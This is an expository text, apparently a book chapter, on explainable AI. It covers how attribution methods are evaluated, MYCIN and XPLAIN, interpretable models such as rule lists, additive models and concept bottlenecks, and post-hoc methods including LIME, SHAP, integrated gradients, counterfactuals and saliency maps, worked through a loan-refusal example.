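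*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generates the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's output, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern. A refused applicant needs the second kind, and by that standard a report that the model used age would be correct. Haufe and colleagues make a criticism that applies to both kinds. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the outputs around one case, was proposed without a definition of which features it should highlight. In practice the algorithm became the definition of importance, so there was almost no way to show that it had highlighted the wrong features.

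### Building an answer key

One way to obtain the second kind of ground truth is to invent a world simple enough for clean experiments. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started from FunnyBirds, an existing set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on the combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body. The procedure is to train a network to name the species, using some birds with missing parts so that such birds are nothing unusual to it. The researchers then delete one part from a picture and record the change in output:

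g = f(x) − f(x without the part).

If the network gives the right species a score of 0.9 with the beak and 0.3 without it, the beak's true importance is the difference, 0.6. A faithful explanation method should also give 0.6. The network doesn't need to be accurate, because this importance score describes how the network behaves, even when its classification is wrong.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into silhouettes, then traced each outline to produce a time series. They also made a table with three numeric features. They tested nine explanation methods across these three kinds of data. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the six methods tried on silhouettes scored between 0.29 and 0.38. Scores on time series ranged from 0.007 to 0.52. Scores on the table ranged from 0.56 for LIME to 0.98 for the gradient, which measures how much the output changes relative to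 a very small change in a feature.

The 0.98 deserves some suspicion. In the table, a feature's true importance is the change in output when that feature drops by one step out of a hundred. That is very nearly the gradient's own formula, so a high score is unsurprising. The poor results on silhouettes and time series are more informative.

An answer key of this kind is reliable only if its formula is. Under the rule about high debts or a missed payment, deleting either fact alone changes nothing, so the formula would give both an importance of zero. The answer key also records which parts mattered but not how the network used them. A method that does well on drawn birds may do badly on real loan files, where deleting a feature can produce an applicant unlike any the model was trained on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept that synthetic tests can only complement tests on real applications.

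### Doing without an answer key

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, try to score explanations on real data without e*. They begin with three requirements for a fair test. It should allow the best explanation to change when the input changes and when the model changes, such as after a weight update. It should also not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

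Their method, AXE, tests an explanation of why a model refused an applicant. It takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the past applicants who most resemble this one on those features alone. If the model refused most of them too, the explanation passes, because the features it picked out predict the model's behaviour. Repeating this for every applicant gives the explanation method an overall score. For a diabetes model's prediction about one patient, SHAP's explanation scored 1.0, LIME's 0.6 and the plain gradient's 0.4.

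Older tests of an explanation change the inputs it lists as important and check whether the model's output changes. Rawal and colleagues show that these tests share a formula with some of the explanation methods they are used to judge, and so favour those methods. They compared the older tests with their own, AXE, on ten models that based decisions on sex or race but were built to make LIME or SHAP report a harmless feature instead. AXE rated the explanation that identified sex or race above the misleading ones every time. One older test failed on three of the ten models, and another failed on seven.

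This is an impressive result against deliberate deception, but AXE measures prediction, and a feature can predict a model's output without causing it. If rent and postcode are correlated, applicants with similar rents will mostly share a postcode, so AXE would give a high score to "low rent" as the explanation of a model that uses postcode and ignores rent. Rawal and colleagues also limit their claims to scores for features in tables of data, so reasons written by a language model would need another test.

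### One network, thousands of explanations

All these tests use only inputs and outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network would settle which explanation is correct, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

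A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. These are different algorithms with the same outputs, and a researcher explaining the network wants to know which one it uses and where.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the whole job alone, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in all. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons' values altered the output exactly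 as changing the step would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

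The lender had to choose between an income model and a rent model because both fitted the same data. Here there is only one model, and all its weights are known, but the tests still do not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models might behave differently, and the later evidence on real models is mixed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a text-copying task from five language models. The circuits had different connections but did the same job, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The differences therefore seem to be incidental results of the search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, varied the analyst's choices, all of them defensible, and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable.

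Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a narrower test on three small language models. Each question took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the first-step question usually made the model favour "Simba" over the correct "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, overwriting either of two non-overlapping groups of the 12 was enough to change the preference. It would then be equally true to say that either group produced the answer. The experiment is small and exploratory, but it suggests that the difficulty also arises outside toy networks.

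How much this matters depends on who needs the explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the competing explanations to two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. All the XOR explanations predict the same output for every input, so someone like the applicant, who can change only the inputs, would lose nothing by picking the wrong one. But an engineer who relied on the wrong one to remove a faulty step could change the wrong part of the network.

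### Many methods and few definitions

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. To support this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined their goal. Tests of faithfulness appeared in 56%, and 11% included a user study.

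The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A 12% error rate makes the two 11% figures rather uncertain, but it is too small to explain the difference between them and 77%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most of them academics. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Another common check was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, measures plausibility. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply,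 but an explanation can also be useful without being faithful.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that it may be too early to lay foundations, since many current methods are broken and theorems about them would be wasted. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and standards of evaluation, which future methods will also need. Another is that some researchers may prefer the quick results of improvised methods. They reply that sound principles will save more effort in the long run, which is plausible but hard to show in advance.

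The third objection is that deep learning flourished long before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation research might do the same. The reply to this one is convincing. Deep learning researchers could see accuracy rise on shared benchmarks even when they could not say why. Explanation research has no such clear signal of progress, even though Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a 2026 review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations.

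## Models whose workings can be read as reasons

In the XOR experiment, full access to a tiny network still left thousands of possible explanations. One way to avoid searching through explanations is to build an interpretable model, whose steps people can follow as it works. The best-known early example was a medical program that displayed its rules when a doctor asked for reasons.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

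MYCIN was a 1970s expert system that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs against them. Specialists supplied its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, a round organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) is probably *Neisseria*, with evidence of strength 0.8 on a scale up to 1.

The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could identify one and checked their conditions. If it lacked the information to check a condition, finding that information became a new goal, which it pursued through further rules or a question to the doctor. It recorded every goal, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

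*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a sample consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types "WHY". MYCIN replies that it is trying to determine the organism's category, and that it has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second "WHY" displays the rule one level up, which uses the category to find the organism's identity. The doctor can also move down a level by typing "HOW" to see how MYCIN established a fact. For the gram stain, it replies that the doctor supplied the fact four questions earlier.

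These answers are faithful because MYCIN takes them from the same rules and records it uses to reach its conclusions. But Preece (2018) notes in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that such traces become hard to follow when the chain of rules is long, and that the ordinary program code behind MYCIN's lists of recommended drugs stayed opaque to users.

### The reasons behind the rules

Researchers found a deeper gap when they tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, which could leave out the medical reasons behind them. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens teeth, but the rule mentions neither fact. A student who asked why would only be shown the rule again. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. For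 example, it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first.

In the previous section's terms, MYCIN gave causes without justifications. The letter citing an applicant's debts gave a justification, but the actual cause of the decision was the postcode.

Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can likewise give good advice without containing the reasoning that went into it. Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. The computer started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller and smaller steps, using two bodies of knowledge:

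- a model of medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm;
- principles about what to do, for example that a patient with a condition that adds to a drug's dangers should get less of the drug.

Combining the principle with the facts produced a step that checks the patient's potassium and lowers the dose if the potassium is low. When a doctor asks why the program checks the potassium level, XPLAIN looks up the principle and facts that produced the step and states them in English.

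Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake. The original program had treated myxedema, a thyroid disorder, as one more condition that makes the heart sensitive to digitalis. Swartout reports in *XPLAIN* (1983) that myxedema did not fit the principle, because its effect does not simply add to those of the other conditions. The medical literature suggested that poor thyroid function mainly slows the body's removal of the drug.

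XPLAIN's justifications are limited to the facts in its medical model, so they do not explain why low potassium disturbs the heart. The method also requires someone to know the reasons and enter them. When a model learns from data, nobody enters reasons for its rules. People may be able to read the rules, but the model contains them only because they fitted the data.

### Short rule lists

A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the outcome. The lender's list might be: if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse; otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, refuse; otherwise, lend. An applicant refused under the second rule can see that missed payments played no part and that lower debts would have led to a loan.

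An algorithm called Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists (CORELS) finds such lists in data. It scores each candidate list by its share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for every rule, and proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores better. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule improves the score only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1% of the cases.

The penalty matters because long lists are hard to read. The twentieth rule applies only to people who did not match any of the first 19, so a reader has to keep all 19 in mind. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. Rule lists also create sharp cutoffs, such as treating debts of 49% and 51% of income quite differently. They also need conditions that mean something to the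 reader, and no short list of conditions on single pixels would recognise a payslip.

### One curve per feature

An additive model avoids the sharp edges. It looks up each feature on a curve of its own and adds the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, and f₁ is the curve for the first feature, x₁. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes.

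Suppose the lender's model starts at −1.5, and the curves add 1.3 for the applicant's debts, 0.4 for income and 0.2 for the length of the loan. The total is 0.4, which corresponds to a 0.60 chance of default, as before. If the applicant paid off enough debt to lower its contribution from 1.3 to 0.3, the total would fall to −0.6 and the chance of default to 0.35. The lender would still refuse, because its cut-off of one in six corresponds to a total of −1.61. The applicant can check this arithmetic with a calculator.

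*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a version that adds terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. An expert who distrusts a curve can redraw it or set it to zero, as doctors could with asthma in the pneumonia model. But that model had 56 components, and Weld and Bansal warn that too many may overwhelm a reader. This version also leaves out any effect that depends on three or more features together.

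Even a simple curve can mislead. In the blood-pressure example from the previous section, a good additive model's curve for age would slope downwards, as if ageing protected people from the disease, although the disease is equally common at every age.

### Deciding from named concepts

Rule lists and additive models work on features that already mean something. Pixels and words need an extra stage, which Koh and colleagues supplied in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains, a network first predicts a set of named concepts, and a second function, such as a weighted sum, makes the decision from those concepts alone.

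For an uploaded document, the concepts might be "names an employer", "shows tax deducted" and "shows a running balance". The second stage would label the document a payslip if the first two scores were high and the third was low. If the network wrongly detected a running balance, a clerk could correct that score and see whether the label changed. Training such a model takes more work than usual because someone has to label every concept in every example, as well as the final answer.

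The design fails if the concepts leave out something the decision needs. Designers can add a channel of unnamed features to carry the missing information, but nobody can read it. The first stage is also still an ordinary network, so the model can show that it detected a tax deduction but not why.

The subtlest failure is concept leakage, which Madsen and colleagues trace to work by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021). A concept score is a decimal, so it can carry more information than a yes or a no. If some bank statements also show tax deducted, training might settle on a tax score of 0.97 for payslips and 0.93 for these statements to get the labels right, and the second stage could then learn to rely on the gap. The model's explanation would be "because it shows tax deducted", even though the score would also encode which kind of document it is.

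One remedy is to train the two stages separately and give the second stage the true concept labels, so the final answer doesn't influence the scores. Another is to round every score to yes or no. Both may reduce accuracy, since the hidden information helps a model whose concepts are incomplete.

### Why this action and not that one

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Weld and Bansal imagine an image recogniser that labels a picture an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. The bird's colour explains why the system did not choose a chickadee, but its wings and beak would better explain why it did not choose a pair of jeans.

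Planning systems are well suited to such questions because they choose actions by working out where each would lead. Suppose a planner sends a delivery van along a back road, and the driver asks why it did not choose the motorway. The system can find the best plan that uses the motorway and compare the two plans' expected times. The back road always takes 36 minutes. The motorway takes 30 minutes with a probability of 0.8, but 80 minutes if there is a jam, so its average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 minutes. The driver learns that the motorway is usually six minutes faster but four minutes slower on average. The same figures show that the motorway would be better if the chance of a jam fell below 12%.

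If the planner compared these two routes, the comparison caused its choice. But many planners save time by ignoring unpromising options. If this one had never considered the motorway, the comparison would be a justification it worked out afterwards. The estimates may also be wrong. Weld and Bansal point out that even a planner that provably finds the best plan relies on descriptions of actions that are usually approximate.

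### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail, should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The usual way to explain one is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin reasons that a perfect imitation could replace the original. If the imitation agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it gives a different output in the other 10% of cases, and a defendant has no way of knowing whether theirs is one of them. Even when the outputs match, the two models can reach them for different reasons.

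Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the fitted model could have used race even if COMPAS did not. If COMPAS had been a readable model, anyone could have checked whether it used race.

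Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin's statement that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" is too broad. It applies to a simple model that imitates the whole of a complicated one, but not to the formal proofs described earlier, which are exactly right about a model without reproducing all of it. However, a defendant is much more likely to get an approximation than a proof.

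### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less well, which is the usual objection to them. She also criticises a chart of the supposed trade-off in DARPA's announcement of its XAI programme. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

For tables of meaningful features, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. A list of three rules from CORELS, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to larger gains because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions. The most accurate models used few features. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by Caruana and colleagues that additive models with pair terms are competitive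 with neural networks when there is a moderate number of meaningful features.

The COMPAS result is less impressive than it sounds, because reoffending is probably hard for any model to predict. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but that is one researcher's experience. The choice of interpretable model also matters, since logistic regression scored well below the neural networks in the pneumonia project. A lender with a table of incomes and debts should probably try a rule list or an additive model first, and use an opaque model only if the gain in accuracy is worth it.

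The main obstacle to using such models may be commercial rather than a lack of accuracy. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a model made of three rules that anyone could copy, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this.

### Language models with a readable layer

Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they acknowledge that no such designs are known for large language models. Explaining the finished model is then often the only option.

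Some researchers are trying to change that. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes codebook features, which make a network build its activations from a limited set of learned vectors. Many of these vectors have a recognisable meaning, although nobody labels them in advance. PRISM, a 2026 design that Madsen and colleagues discuss, forms each prediction from a mixture of learned prototypes, each corresponding to a group of similar training examples.

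Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, went further and built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. The layer splits the network's final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The part k comes from named concepts, u comes from unnamed concepts that the model learns itself, and ε is the remainder. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. An automated system produced a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text. To limit leakage, the researchers fed the correct concepts into the layer early in training and gradually withdrew them.

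To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, they trained smaller networks with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. The reduction was small and did not grow with scale. Steerling itself averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with two to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, and three of the five models in that comparison exceeded 50%. These models also differ in their training data and methods, so the paired experiment, whose result is encouraging, is better evidence of the layer's effect than these gaps are.

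It is less clear how much of Steerling a person can read. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of the size of the contributions to its output, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 to a word's score, unnamed concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 90%, but a reader could name the source of only 10% of the score. Instruction training also increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, from 1.5 to 2.9 on the researchers' measure.

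The named concepts mostly describe what a text is about. If Steerling wrote a refusal letter, the applicant might learn from the layer that "household debt" had contributed to a sentence, but not which facts had led to the refusal. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The layers that determine which concepts are active are ordinary transformer layers.

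## Explaining a finished model from its inputs and outputs

If a lender already relies on a neural network that nobody can interpret, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, and researchers were still testing them in 2026. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are feature attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

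Suppose the refused applicant has missed three payments and owes 60% of a year's income, and the model estimates the risk of default at 0.60. An engineer compares this person with a reference applicant who has missed no payments, owes 30%, and has an estimated risk of 0.10. Changing only the reference applicant's missed payments to three raises the risk to 0.30. Changing only the debts to 60% raises it to 0.20, and changing both raises it to 0.60. The two changes add 0.20 and 0.10 separately, but 0.50 together. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and attribution methods differ in how they divide it between the two inputs.

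### A straight line near one applicant

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the model with a much simpler one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It works in four steps:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture.
2. Switch off random sets of parts and record the model's output f(z) for each altered input z.
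3. Give each altered input a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model g to these outputs, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms.

The fitting step chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²).

D(z) is the distance from the original input, σ sets how quickly the weights fall, and Ω is a penalty for complicated explanations.

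In the loan example, switching a feature off means replacing the applicant's value with the reference applicant's, so there are only four possible forms. Suppose the applicant's own form gets a weight of 1, each form with one feature off gets ½, and the form with both off gets ¼. Without the penalty, the best fit is

g = 0.011 + 0.333 × (missed payments) + 0.233 × (debts),

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. The engineer would conclude that the missed payments mattered more. For the applicant's own form, g gives about 0.58, slightly below the model's 0.60, because no weighted sum can reproduce the extra effect of the combination.

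The scores depend on the weights. With equal weights they would be 0.30 and 0.20, and if the weights fell very steeply they would approach 0.40 and 0.30. Someone has to choose σ, and nothing in the model determines the right value. Rawal and colleagues warn that changing LIME's settings can turn a feature's score from strongly positive to strongly negative. With more features, LIME also has to use a random sample of altered inputs, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results.

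The choice of parts matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches of the picture on and off cannot reveal that rule, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

### Dividing the risk fairly

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts a standard method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. The resulting method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

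If the engineer adds the missed payments first, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If the debts are already there, adding the missed payments raises it from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 0.40. The missed payments' share is the average of these increases, 0.30. For the debts, the increases are 0.10 and 0.30, so their share is 0.20. The two shares add up to 0.50, the difference in risk between the two applicants.

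For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are on. The factorial factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of giving each feature one additive score that has three properties:

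- the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output;
- a feature that is absent from the input gets zero;
- if a change to the model increases a feature's contribution, or leaves it the same, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

LIME's scores in the loan example broke the first of these because they added up to 0.58. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's fitting step returns the Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula. That formula forces the fit to match the model exactly when all features are on and when all are off.

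People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it only determines how to divide the total, not what it means for a feature to be "off". Lundberg and Lee average over the features that are off, defining v(S) as the model's expected output over the data, given the features in S. Because this is hard to calculate, practical versions often assume that features vary independently, and so feed the model combinations of values that no real applicant has. They also have to approximate the sum, because the 21 features in the LendingClub experiment form 2²¹ sets, or about 2.1 million.

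### The same refusal, a different comparison

Suppose the engineer picks a different reference applicant, who has missed one payment but has no debts. The model and the refused applicant stay the same.

| Values taken from the refused applicant | Reference: no missed payments, debts of 30% | Reference: one missed payment, no debts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Missed payments only | 0.30 | 0.25 |
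| Debts only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Share of missed payments** | **0.30** | **0.125** |
| **Share of debts** | **0.20** | **0.325** |

The ranking reverses with the debt-free reference. Missed payments add 0.10 if they come first and 0.15 if they come second, while debts add 0.30 or 0.35. Both calculations are correct. The applicant's missed payments contribute more than the debts when the reference person has a clean record and moderate debts, but less when that person has no debts.

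The question "Why was I refused?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the alternative to compare the refusal with. The driver who asked about the motorway in the previous section named the alternative, but someone reading a chart of SHAP scores may not know that the scores depend on one. SHAP normally averages over many reference applicants, but the lender must still choose whether to average over everyone who applied or only those it accepted.

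### Adding up slopes

The gradient, the slope of the output at a given input, is an obvious candidate for an attribution, but it can miss a feature that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

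Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to follow a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x and add up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, so the method is practical for pictures with thousands of pixels. The usual reference for a picture is a black image.

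Even with the same reference, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. Suppose a model sets a loan at the smaller of two limits, £1,000 based on income and £3,000 based on savings, and the reference for both limits is zero. The income limit is always the smaller along the straight line from the reference to these values, so integrated gradients give income the full £1,000. Shapley values give £500 to each, because neither limit allows any loan until the other has risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. It seems more accurate to say that integrated gradients show which limit was holding the loan down, while Shapley values show which features had to be present for there to be a loan.

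### The smallest change that reverses the decision

None of these scores tells the applicant how to get a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling people what would have had to be different. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have agreed at £45,000. They had European data protection law in mind, but the method itself is a search for the nearest input with the desired output:

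minimise over x′, for increasing λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x′ is now the changed input the method searches for, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

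d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of past applicants from the median on feature k. A change in a feature that varies widely then counts as small. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which makes the explanation short.

The lender in our example refuses anyone whose risk exceeds one in six, or about 0.167. According to the table, a clean payment record would lower the applicant's risk only to 0.20, and clearing all the debts would lower it only to 0.25. The lender would still refuse after either change alone, which the applicant could not have learned from the SHAP shares. Changing both features would work. For example, matching one of the two reference applicants would lower the risk to 0.10 or 0.15.

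Suppose the MAD is 1 for missed payments and 15 percentage points for debts. The distance to the person with no missed payments is then 3/1 + 30/15 = 5, and the distance to the debt-free person is 2/1 + 60/15 = 6, so the person with no missed payments is closer. If the MAD for debts were 40 points, the distances would be 3.75 and 3.5, and the recommendation would switch to matching the debt-free person. A counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of distance, which is as open as the choice of reference applicant it avoids.

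Wachter and colleagues saw this in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a low predicted grade, they looked for input changes that would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the grade average rose from 2.7 to an absurd 8.4 and the exam score barely changed. With the MAD version, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. For the black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's bias.

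Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed form. But it only describes how the model behaves, so the applicant may be unable to make the change. The formula treats features as independent, so a counterfactual might require an applicant to double their income while staying in the same job. It might also require them to have no missed payments when they have already missed three. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

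### Maps that ignored the network

Researchers usually display an attribution for a picture as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with high scores. A map that highlights a bird's head looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until all the learned weights were gone. At each stage it compared the new saliency map with the original. A separate test shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on those pictures. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce quite different maps when the weights are randomised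 or the network is trained on shuffled labels.

The plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the layers, failed badly. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what is wrong with a network, because the map would look just as sensible if the network had learned nothing.

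With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and so the picture itself shows through. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. A person looking at the map could easily have missed the change in signs.

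*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified these results by finding that the outcome depends on the pictures. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to a new type of image classifier, whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

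### Six methods, one prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often different methods agree when explaining the same prediction. They applied LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods to models for criminal risk scores, credit, news topics and photographs. Their measures included the share of top features that two explanations have in common, whether those features have the same sign, and whether they appear in the same order.

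On the criminal risk data, which had seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which had 20 features, and still more on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the news articles had the same rank in both explanations. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and another gradient method, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had encountered such conflicts at work, and one had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

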